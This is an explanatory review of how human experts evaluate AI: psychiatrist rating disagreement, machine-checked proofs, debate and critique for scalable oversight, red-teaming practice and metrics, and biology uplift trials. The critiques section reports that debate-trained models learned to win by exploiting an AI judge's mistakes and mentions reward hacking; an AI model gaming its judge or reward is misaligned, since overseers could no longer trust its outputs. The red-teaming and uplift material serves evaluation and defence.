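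In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different ideas of what a good reply does. Expert A, who gave the highest ratings (an average of 4.19), asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Replies that avoided harm generally passed, even if they did little to help. Expert B, who averaged 3.76, cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help. For B, a safe reply was a failure if it was "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". Expert C, who averaged 3.64, wanted replies to take account of the user's culture and stage of life, which an AI usually can't know.

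The experts differed most in their ratings for boundaries. Expert C gave a high rating only when the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, and C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Expert A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. A's ratings averaged 3.82, and C's averaged 2.13.

The psychiatrists had different standards for boundaries, but the alpha of −0.203 doesn't show that they ranked the replies in opposite orders. Jafari and colleagues interpret it as a sign that some raters scored a reply low when others scored it high. This can't be quite right, because C gave almost every reply the same score. Alpha is negative because A's and C's ratings of the same reply usually differed more than two ratings drawn at random from the whole set, and many of those random pairs would come from the same person.

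### Averaging incompatible standards

Suppose two psychiatrists rate a reply that refers the user to a doctor but never mentions that it comes from an AI. Expert A gives it a 4 for boundaries because A believes it does what it should, while Expert C gives it a 2 because C believes it lacks something essential. A reward model trained on their average of 3 would learn to rate the reply as middling, a standard that neither psychiatrist holds.

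The effect depends on how the developer uses the average. If the developer only ranks replies, C's nearly constant rating of 2 lowers every average by about the same amount, so the other two psychiatrists decide the order almost entirely. If the developer requires an average of at least 3.5, a reply rated 4, 4 and 2 fails with an average of 3.33, even though two of the three experts approve of it. C then has something close to a veto. A developer could produce either result without intending to.

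More psychiatrists would make the average more stable. If one rater has reliability ρ, the average of *k* similar raters has a reliability of

*k*ρ ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

By this formula, the panel would need nine psychiatrists to reach an excellent overall ICC of 0.75, and 32 to reach it for boundaries. But its average score would still combine incompatible standards, and would shift if the organisers recruited more people who think like C. OpenAI worked with more than 80 licensed experts on a benchmark described in its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). Developers could use a group that large to find out how common each standard is, but only if they keep the individual verdicts.

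A compromise is sometimes the best choice. A general chatbot doesn't know who its user is, so a reply that all three psychiatrists find acceptable may be safer than one that two rate highly and the third considers dangerous. Both replies could average 4, the first with ratings of 4, 4 and 4 and the second with 5, 5 and 2, so a developer who wants broad acceptance would also have to look at the lowest rating.

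Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they rate anything, and labelling each rating with that approach. The developer of a crisis line could then give more weight to experts whose approach suits crisis lines. The researchers also suggest treating strong disagreement among experts as a reason for a model to respond more cautiously or for a person to review the case.

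### How much the study proves

With only three raters, each philosophy has one representative. Rater C may be strict because of a commitment to cultural context, or may be strict in general and have given that reason when asked. No psychiatrist rated the same reply twice, so some of the apparent disagreement between them may come from inconsistency in each psychiatrist's own ratings. The ICC also falls when the items are similar in quality, and four recent models may have written mostly acceptable replies.

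Jafari and colleagues' account of C's views also conflicts with their scoring scale. They state that 5 is the best score on every quality, but later interpret C's high harm scores (4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood) as a sign that C saw the most potential harm. If 5 was the best score throughout, C was the most lenient of the three about harm.

Splitting the question in two could probably remove some of the disagreement about boundaries. Psychiatrists should be able to agree on whether a reply mentions that it comes from an AI and whether it suggests professional help. They would still disagree about whether the reminder is necessary, but the developer could see that dispute and decide it openly. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would help, because one expert would have to give up a defensible view. Their evidence fits that explanation but can't rule out a badly defined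 scale.

The psychiatrists also saw single replies without patient history. Expert B pointed out that each rater has to imagine the recipient, and that different raters may imagine different people. A fuller history would probably help, though clinicians disagree even about patients they can examine. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, in which agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis.

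The study is good evidence that trained experts can disagree badly even when they use the same rubric. Jafari and colleagues call it an existence proof and want other panels to repeat it. The study can't show how often such disagreement happens, even in psychiatry.

### When agreement is higher

The upper end of the DSM-5 range shows that psychiatrists can agree well on some questions. Experts in other fields have also agreed more than Jafari's panel did. The trained writers who compared AI and human imitations of famous authors had a kappa of up to 0.67 on quality, and the psychology students who rated therapy sessions reached good to excellent agreement after training. These studies used different tasks and statistics, so their results can't be used to rank the professions. Agreement may be easier when the evidence is in the text. Jafari's psychiatrists agreed most about active listening,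 which can be seen in the reply's wording, and least about what an AI ought to disclaim.

Discussion usually brings experts' judgments closer together, as it may have in SummEval's second round, but it can do so without making them more accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), small groups of lay people discussed scientific claims for 3 to 10 minutes. Their answers were 63.0% correct before the discussion and 62.2% correct afterwards.

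When panels of three AI judges had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for those in the majority. All three judges were copies of one model, so the result may not apply to human experts, but it supports Jafari and colleagues' worry that long discussions may measure conformity. Recording each expert's verdict before any discussion lets organisers see who changed their mind.

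### What experts can still check

Jafari's psychiatrists could at least understand everything they were rating. Experts increasingly face outputs they couldn't have produced and can't easily follow. For example, models have outscored virologists on questions about laboratory work and have solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades.

An expert can still judge much of such an output. A doctor may know that a treatment plan doesn't account for something about the patient that nobody told the model. An engineer can see that a design solves a different problem from the one the client described. Experts can also judge whether a correct result is worth having, much as Epoch AI's staff did when they marked models down for missing the key finding. But they may be unable to check a long chain of reasoning in which any step could be wrong, especially if the model uses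 methods they don't know.

One way to check an AI's work is to redo it and compare the results. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) asked domain experts to oversee an AI that graded students' tests. Most began by grading the tests themselves, which removed the benefit of using the AI, and they disliked the task. They later decided to check only a subset, such as tests with zero or full marks, where they expected the AI to do worse.

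Checking a random sample usually catches common errors but can easily miss rare ones. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an AI model and had to withdraw three. A mathematician who checked 50 of them at random would have had only a 19% chance of reading any of the three, however skilled they were.

### Machine-checked proofs

The 722 manuscripts covered 372 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. A mathematician may need weeks to check one research paper, so no group of experts could have checked all the manuscripts as fast as the model wrote them.

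OpenAI withdrew three preprints the day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. None of the withdrawn papers did. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, usually by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean code compiles only if every step follows, so a persuasive but invalid argument fails. This removes the weakness that let models in earlier experiments win approval for wrong answers.

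Writing such proofs used to take too long for routine use. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines of code.

Lean checks that a proof establishes a particular statement, so someone still has to check that it's the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

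for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3 then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed, but no proof of it will compile. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. If a programmer accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and at most 2, the statement would apply to no numbers, and a trivial proof would compile.

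An expert can spot the missing condition in Xena's example at a glance, but some statements are much longer. The company Axiom had its AI formalise the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The definitions needed to understand the statement take about 5,600 lines of code. They include definitions of the sporadic groups, a set of exceptional cases. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. Xena thinks the proof in Axiom's code is the best evidence that the statement is right.

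A paper can also come with valid Lean code that covers only part of it. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main result. Its earlier release of ten results, described in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, included a Lean certificate for each argument.

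Machine checking saves experts most of the work of verifying a proof, but they still have to read the statement and its definitions. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues support large-scale formalisation but oppose calls to do it as fast as possible, because they think a poor job would probably do lasting damage.

### Whether a result matters

Even after a proof has been checked, mathematicians have to judge whether the theorem matters. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presents a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners, including Tao. They accept that AI can solve major open problems in many fields, but argue that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because it generally required a new idea, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching.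 The signatories fear that a large number of solutions announced in a rush will leave no time for this work.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that mathematicians' idea of understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups was already too long for any one person to absorb. It may take many mathematicians to interpret what an AI produces, but he doesn't think this is necessarily a flaw.

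Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, so the dispute is mainly about whether AI will help or hinder that understanding. Both sides leave interpretation to human experts. OpenAI plans to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the mathematicians advising the company called the October release "the beginning, not the completion".

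### Testing help for weaker judges

Most subjects have no automatic checker like Lean. No program can verify that a reply to a suicidal person is good or that a business plan is sound. Researchers therefore study scalable oversight, the problem of how to help people supervise models that outperform them at a task.

Sandwiching is a way to test such methods while experts can still check the answer. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) credits the design to Cotra (2021) and Bowman and colleagues (2022). A non-expert, using the help the researchers are testing, supervises a model that is capable of the task but may not do what the non-expert wants. Experts who can judge the output reliably take no part until the end, when the researchers use their judgment to measure how much the help achieved. The design is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between the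 non-expert's and the experts'.

Suppose non-experts judge 55% of answers correctly on their own and 70% with a model's help, while experts judge 90% correctly. The help closes 15 points of the 35-point gap, or 43%. But if the model alone is right 80% of the time, the non-experts would do better to accept its judgments.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which human judges received AI assistance. Neither found an overall advantage over simpler arrangements, such as asking the model questions. In the second study, experts considered much of the AI-written research guidance unhelpful, so better guidance might have produced a better result.

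Sandwiching also needs experts who can reliably tell good answers from bad. Jafari's psychiatrists would be a poor choice for judging boundaries, because the non-expert's score would depend on which of them marked the answers. In mathematics, Lean can do part of the expert's job by checking the proof.

### Debate

In a debate, two equally capable AI models argue for opposing answers, and a person or weaker model decides which is right. Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018. A judge who couldn't find the flaw in an argument may recognise it once the opposing model points it out. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge can ask it questions.

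Carro and colleagues summarise the mixed early results on debate. In 2022, short debates did not improve judges' accuracy on the QuALITY reading test. In 2023, debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. By 2024, researchers had found that without such a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting judges answer directly.

Their own experiments, published in October 2026, used Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters and included 507 human participants. The questions covered ten unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, saw the models argue in three short turns each, and chose again. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. The table shows the share who chose the true statement.

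| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, single judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

All three gains from debate were statistically significant, but even in the best result, about a third of verdicts were wrong. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the single judges started well below that. If the debate had merely confused them into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen by about 9 of the 16 points they gained. They also finished only 9 points ahead of the consultancy group, which had started higher.

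Among single judges and members of discussion groups, 75.0% of verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 after the debate were correct, compared with 61.3% of all verdicts. Only 27.6% of verdicts reached that level of confidence, so an organiser would still need another way to settle most questions.

Debate helped AI judges less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so these tests show little about how debate would help a judge who doesn't.

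*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19. Human judges' accuracy rose by 6.9% with debate and fell by 1.3% with consultancy, which supports the earlier result for human judges. But AI judges don't always do badly. With debate, those imitating particular kinds of people were 78.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for the humans.

Both studies used questions with known answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used subjective questions, so nobody could calculate the judges' accuracy. Its models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. If two models debated whether a chatbot must always remind users that it is an AI, one side might therefore win because the models already favored it. The debate could still help psychiatrists see each other's reasons, but it couldn't establish which of them was right.

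### AI-written critiques

A critique is simpler than a debate. One model lists possible faults in an answer, and the judge decides which are real. Critiques should help most with omissions, which readers rarely notice on their own.

The main difficulty is that critics looking for errors can also object to sound arguments. In experiments by Park and colleagues, one AI judge had a description of the error types and another looked specifically for omissions. Suppose two critics, each as accurate as one of these judges, read 100 arguments, 20 of which lack a necessary step. The first would flag 16 of the faulty arguments and 16 of the sound ones, so half its objections would be justified. The second would flag 18 faulty arguments and 40 sound ones, so only 31% of its objections would be justified.

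Someone has to sort the justified objections from the rest. An expert may do this much faster than they could find the missing steps unaided. A lay user may be no better at judging an objection than at judging the original argument, and could reject good answers as a result. Park and colleagues did not show the objections to people, so their figures measure the critic's accuracy but not how much it would help a human judge.

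Developers may also be slow to adopt these methods. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such scalable oversight methods in production. Training on the judge's verdicts could also teach models to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which debate training improved accuracy on math problems, but the debaters also learned to win by exploiting the AI judge's mistakes. They also cite another 2026 study, which found that debate training reduced reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) compared with ordinary training on AI feedback.

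## Who finds harmful behaviour in red teaming

Debate and critiques help a judge assess an answer that already exists. In red teaming, someone first has to get the model to produce a harmful answer.

### Red teaming as a search

To find a flaw, a tester has to try something that triggers it and then recognise that the result is harmful. The finding also has to reach someone who can act on it.

Different kinds of expertise help at different steps. A chemist knows which outputs would be dangerous and can tell a working procedure from a useless one. A specialist red teamer knows how models tend to fail, and so is more likely to get a harmful output. Members of a stereotyped group may recognise an insult that others read as neutral.

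Let *p* be the chance that a tester triggers and recognises a particular flaw in one hour. The chance of finding it within *n* hours is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Two testers might each trigger the flaw in 10% of their hours. If one recognises it half the time, that tester's chance of finding it in a given hour, *p*, is 5%. If the other recognises it one time in twenty, *p* is 0.5%.

| | *p* = 5% | *p* = 0.5% |
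|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding the flaw in 40 hours | 87% | 18% |
| Hours needed for an 87% chance | 40 | about 410 |
| Chance that the flaw exists after 40 hours without finding it, if it was 50% before | 11% | 45% |

If the first tester finds nothing in 40 hours, that is fairly good evidence that the model doesn't have the flaw, but the same result from the second tester is almost no evidence. If a company reports "40 hours of red teaming, nothing found" without describing the testers, readers can't tell which kind of result it is.

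The formula tends to overestimate the chance of finding the behaviour because it assumes that every hour is equally productive. Testers run out of ideas, so their later hours usually add less. The result also depends on who works those hours. Ten people who work four hours each also put in 40 hours, but if only one of them has a 5% chance per hour and the other nine would never think of the right question, the team's chance is 19%.

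### What testers try

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of prompts for red teaming. Twenty described the task as exploring a huge space of possible prompts, and wanted to cover as much of it as they could. The other two thought of it as detecting offensive or contradictory text.

All 22 participants had a background in computer science, and 15 were doctoral students. Nineteen tested only single messages, although some harms emerge over a longer conversation. Ten reused other people's collections, so what one team overlooks can also be missing from another team's tests. The researchers recruited participants through public datasets and only three worked in industry, so company red teams may be quite different.

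Red-teaming exercises can also differ widely in what they find. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) compared dialogues from their own exercise at Google DeepMind with dialogues from two earlier ones, an Anthropic exercise that used crowdworkers and a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference. They added conversations that users of an AI system had flagged as undesirable, and sorted everything into 20 themes. The table shows the share of each collection that fell under four of these themes.

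| Theme | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Gender and race bias, women | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Personal and financial data | 3% | 13% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | 0.4% | 1% | 30% |

The red teamers in STAR were told to look for bias against particular groups, so their 25% is unsurprising. The last row is more worrying, because nearly a third of user complaints belonged to a theme that all three exercises had barely covered. Some of these complaints may have been about unhelpful rather than harmful advice, and the collections came from different AI systems. Still, anyone who wanted to know what would bother users would have learned little from these red teams.

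### How instructions shape the search

The instructions given to red teamers can narrow or widen their search for harmful behaviour. Feffer and colleagues measured this using an AI model as the attacker, so that only the instructions changed. They took the instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm (to a person's autonomy, body or mind) at three levels of detail. The attacker used all 45 versions against five models, and another model judged the 20,812 usable results.

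Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded less often when the instructions included definitions of harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). The level of detail mattered less. Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instructions named only a broad area of harm, 16.1% when they named a narrower area and 17.3% when they added a specific harm.

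The kind of harm red teamers were told to look for affected their success nearly as much as the model they targeted, though neither effect was large. Feffer and colleagues estimated that a typical switch to a different kind of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and a typical switch to a different model by about 1.31. Increases of this size would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively.

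Part of this difference may come from the model's safeguards rather than the wording of the instructions. If a model has better safeguards against physical harm than against psychological harm, the two instructions measure different things and should give different results. The findings about examples and definitions are also uncertain, because they depend on comparing five sets of instructions that differed in many other ways.

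It is also unclear how far the results apply to people. An experienced tester may ignore poor instructions and follow a hunch, while a crowdworker who wants to get paid probably won't. If so, instructions would matter most for the testers with the least expertise, but the experiment did not vary expertise.

### Who takes part

Of the 228 exercises and methods that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, 190 were automated and 38 relied on people. Their appendix sorts only 15 of the 38 by the participants' expertise. Nine used domain experts and four used expert red teamers, with one counted in both groups. Two used crowdworkers, and one was open to the general public. Pay ranged from $38 for a short session to $2,000 for ten hours of a cybersecurity professional's time.

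These exercises can't show which kind of tester finds the most. They differed in the model, the time allowed, the type of harm and the definition of success, so a higher success rate in one could have many causes. Studies in which crowdworkers, domain experts and specialist red teamers test the same model seem to be rare. It is plausible that specialists find more, but that belief is based mostly on common sense.

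A fair comparison would give each group the same model, instructions and hours, and have the same judges assess everything they found. It should count the different flaws each group found, because a hundred crowdworkers may all report the same easy one. It should also include a mixed team, because a chemist and a specialist red teamer working together might find flaws that neither would find alone, since the chemist knows what to look for and the red teamer knows how to get the model to produce it.

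### What counts as a success

Researchers usually summarise red teaming with an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced a harmful output. This rate depends on what they count as harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm. Twenty-three gave no definition. Most of the others took one from earlier work or left the definition to whichever program judged the outputs.

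To see how much this matters, Wan and colleagues gave the same outputs to eight automated evaluators from those papers. The outputs came from two older models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, and the first author labelled 1,040 of them by hand. The table shows the attack success rate according to the first author and two of the evaluators.

| Evaluator | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
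| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Llama-3 appeared to be the more robust of the two models when judged only by the HarmBench classifier, but the less robust when judged only by OpenAI Moderation. The two models were within one percentage point of each other under the other six evaluators.

The reversal is weaker than it looks. The HarmBench gap could be due to chance, given the number of comparisons. Much of the OpenAI Moderation gap came from plain mistakes. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama-3 responses that the human had not counted as successes, and 32 of these were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The HarmBench classifier's misses look more like a difference in standards, since 14 of the 16 Llama-3 successes it missed were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news.

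The measured success rate also depends on how harmful a response must be to count as a success. One evaluator rated harm from 1 to 5. Counting ratings of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only ratings of 5 gave 1.3%.

How much expertise a judge needs depends on how harmful behaviour is defined. Some evaluators count any response that isn't a refusal as harmful, which a lay user can easily check. By that standard, a model that answers a request for fake news with an obvious joke has failed. Others count only outputs that could plausibly cause harm, and judging that can take a lot of knowledge. Someone with programming experience can tell whether malicious code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country.

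Wan and colleagues mixed the two standards in their own labels. For weapons and hacking, an answer that gave steps counted as a success even if the steps would fail. For fake news, the answer had to be capable of causing harm. The first rule is cautious and does not require specialist judgment from annotators, but it also counts fluent answers that would not work as dangerous. It would be a poor way to estimate how much a model could help an attacker, which uplift trials try to measure directly.

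Raters who lack the knowledge to judge how dangerous a prompt is may react to its wording instead. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that prompts with the same dangerous meaning but different wording received harm ratings up to 100 points apart. It argues that raters without the relevant expertise form an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out in the text. Those swings are probably extreme cases, and experts would need to rate the same prompts to show that expertise prevents them. The paper sensibly suggests giving raters differently worded versions of the same prompt and having experts review some of their verdicts.

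*ExpGuard* (2026), a safety test for specialised subjects such as finance, had experts check labels produced by a group of language models. The experts agreed with the models very closely, which might mean that models can do much of the routine labelling. However, the finance experts started from the models' labels and corrected them, and people who see a label first may be inclined to accept it. Having the experts label a sample without seeing the models' labels would be a stronger test.

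### Lived experience

Recognising some harms takes knowledge that people don't get from a degree. Researchers built the *DICES Dataset* (2023) to study how ratings of a chatbot's safety vary with the rater's background. It contains over 2.5 million ratings of only 1,340 conversations. The researchers warned that they could not yet fully separate sincere differences of opinion from disagreement caused by mistakes, badly designed tasks or poor material.

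Weidinger and colleagues went further by comparing people inside and outside a targeted group both as attackers and as raters. Their 225 red teamers tried to make a model produce harmful output, including hateful or stereotyped statements about people of a particular gender, race or both. Members of the targeted group rated most of the resulting dialogues, and outsiders also rated some.

Insiders judged that the model had broken the rule against hate speech in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The smaller gap for stereotypes is a little surprising, because they are often subtler than hate speech, so one might expect insiders to have a bigger advantage there.

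The written explanations suggest why the groups disagreed. Insiders more often objected when the model referred to their group indirectly or repeated a flattering stereotype. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark. The groups therefore differed in what they objected to, not just in how strict they were, and a panel of only one group would have missed some of the other's concerns.

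However, insiders were not significantly more successful attackers than outsiders. Lived experience seems to have affected people's judgements of harmful outputs more than their ability to elicit them. An organiser might therefore let outsiders do most of the attacking and ask insiders to judge the results. Insiders could still have had a small advantage that went undetected, and they might think of different attacks even if they succeed equally often.

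### The cost to participants

Asking people to make a chatbot insult their own group can hurt them. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, who face a widespread stereotype that they are less capable. Each had 45 minutes to make a chatbot produce harmful content about people like them.

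The participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful (63%), 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful. Many drew on their own lives. One former private tutor had heard that parents in some areas wanted only tutors from prestigious universities, and based a test on this that an outsider might never have thought of.

The study had no comparison group of outsiders, so it can't show how much this experience helped. The participants also judged their own attempts, and may have been generous after working hard on them. A model that produces a stereotype when someone tries to elicit one may rarely do so in ordinary use.

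Participants' distress and negative feelings both rose by about one standard deviation, a large effect. They became more conscious of stigma and thought less well of their group, or of how others saw it, but their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20 participants because their reactions were worrying. Some felt ashamed, and some felt their future might not turn out well.

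These effects occurred even though Kim and colleagues took unusual care. They turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, monitored distress, provided a meditation break and offered free counselling. A less careful exercise could do more harm. However, the researchers measured these changes immediately after the task, and no participant later reported lasting distress.

Many participants also valued the work. Fourteen said that 45 minutes was too short, and in interviews people said that protecting others like them gave them a sense of agency. Excluding them for their own good would be wrong, but organisers should treat the emotional strain as one of the test's downsides. Having outsiders do the attacking would reduce that strain only partly, because insiders would still have to read the model's output.

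### What happens to the findings

Even a skilled tester achieves little if the organisation doesn't want to hear about problems. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. In most of the cases they describe, testing began only after developers had built the product, and sometimes just before its release. By then, fixing a serious flaw could be expensive and delay the release.

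One tester recalled that by the fifth day, his boss was hinting that the red team should let the defenders win. Another had helped find a way to pause the sensors behind a weather prediction system. Managers eventually ordered the team to stop its attacks, and the defenders could not fix the flaw.

Organisations also limited what their testers looked for. In one government project, testers received a list of four to five thousand sensitive words and checked whether the model would use them. This approach might miss a harmful answer that used none of those words.

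One interviewee said that internal testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for flaws related to that training and become less creative. This is a good reason to include some outside testers, even if they know less about the model.

Subject experts didn't always understand users either. A team building a therapy chatbot invited psychologists to help. The psychologists' questionnaires were sound, but users found them confusing or unsatisfying when they came from an AI. The team shortened them because people with possible psychological problems often became impatient. Users responded to the chatbot differently from how the psychologists knew patients respond to a therapist.

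Many red teamers had little experience or authority. More than half of the interviewees had done red teaming for less than a year. One red team consisted of four part-time interns, and another had six junior testers facing 17 senior engineers. A junior employee who finds a serious flaw may be reluctant to argue with the people who built the system.

Ren and colleagues recruited their interviewees through social networks and personal contacts, and relied only on their accounts of what happened. The interviews can't show how common these problems are, or whether they are worse in China than elsewhere. But the incentives the interviewees describe would exist in any company that wants to release a product on time, which is one argument for embedding outside assessors who can publish what they find.

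Suppressed findings also limit what extra testing can achieve. Suppose a team has an 87% chance of finding a flaw, but managers hold back half of all serious findings. The public then has about a 44% chance of hearing about the flaw. Doubling the testing hours would raise the team's chance to 98%, but the public's chance to only about 49%.

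## Whose skills an uplift study measures

A red team that gets a dangerous answer out of a model has shown that the answer is available, but not that anyone could use it. A person who has never worked in a laboratory may not know what to ask, may not recognise good advice, or may understand the advice but lack the manual skill to follow it. Uplift studies test whether people can make use of a model's help by giving them a task, letting only some of them use AI, and comparing the results.

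Uplift is how much better people perform a task with AI than with other resources, usually the internet. The simplest way to measure it is a ratio:

uplift = success rate with AI ÷ success rate without AI

An uplift of 1 means that AI made no difference, and an uplift of 2 means that people succeeded twice as often with it. Statisticians call this number a risk ratio, even when the outcome being measured is success.

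The ratio describes a model and a group of people together. In this invented example, three groups use the same model for the same task.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 2% | 6% | 3.0 | 4 |
| Graduate students | 20% | 40% | 2.0 | 20 |
| Experts | 80% | 88% | 1.1 | 8 |

A study of novices would correctly report that the model triples their chances of success, and a study of experts would also be correct to report that it barely helps. The experts already succeed 80% of the time, so their uplift can't exceed 1.25. The ratio also doesn't show how many people can do the task with the model's help. Novices have the highest uplift here, but 94% of them still fail, and the graduate students gain five times as many successes per person.

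Novices can also get less help from a model than it is able to give. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly. A novice who asks the right question half the time and successfully follows good advice half the time gets usable help in only 20% of cases (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5). An expert who manages each of those steps 90% of the time gets it in 65% of cases, though the expert may already have known many of the answers.

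### Participants, graders and expert baselines

Experts can have three roles in an uplift study. They can be participants, who attempt the task with or without AI, or graders, who decide how well the participants did. They can also provide a baseline by doing the same task, so that readers can compare the novices' scores with theirs. When a company reports that experts were involved in a study, it could mean any of these.

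The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial by Anthropic that used different people as participants and graders. Participants, hired through two contractors, had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. They were split into two groups of 8 to 10 people. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

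In a trial like this, the graders' knowledge matters as much as the participants'. If graders mistake fluent plans for workable ones, part of the measured uplift is only that the plans became more convincing. A trial that measures a physical result, such as whether cells in a dish are alive, mostly avoids this problem because the result doesn't depend on a grader's judgment.

### The first biology studies

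Two studies from early 2024, using models that are now long out of date, found no clear uplift. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students with some training in biology. Some participants had only the internet and others also had GPT-4. On a 10-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. It raised completeness by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students.

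None of these gains was statistically significant. If the gains were real, the experts gained more than the students, which is the opposite of what we would expect if experts had little left to learn. The experts may have asked better questions and thrown out more bad answers.

Mouton, Lucas and Guest published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* for RAND, a research institute, the same month. They had 36 people, ranging from novices to experts, plan attacks using either the internet alone or the internet and one of two language models. One model slightly raised the plans' scores and the other slightly lowered them, but neither difference was significant. The models still had their safeguards, and refusals hindered participants, so the study measured how useful the public products were. The models might have been more useful without safeguards.

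Both studies judged written work, so they left open whether AI could help someone succeed in an actual laboratory.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested this in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. It involved 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant methods. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

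Participants worked for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks used harmless materials and together imitated the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no guidance or instructions, and had to work out which equipment and supplies to use. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

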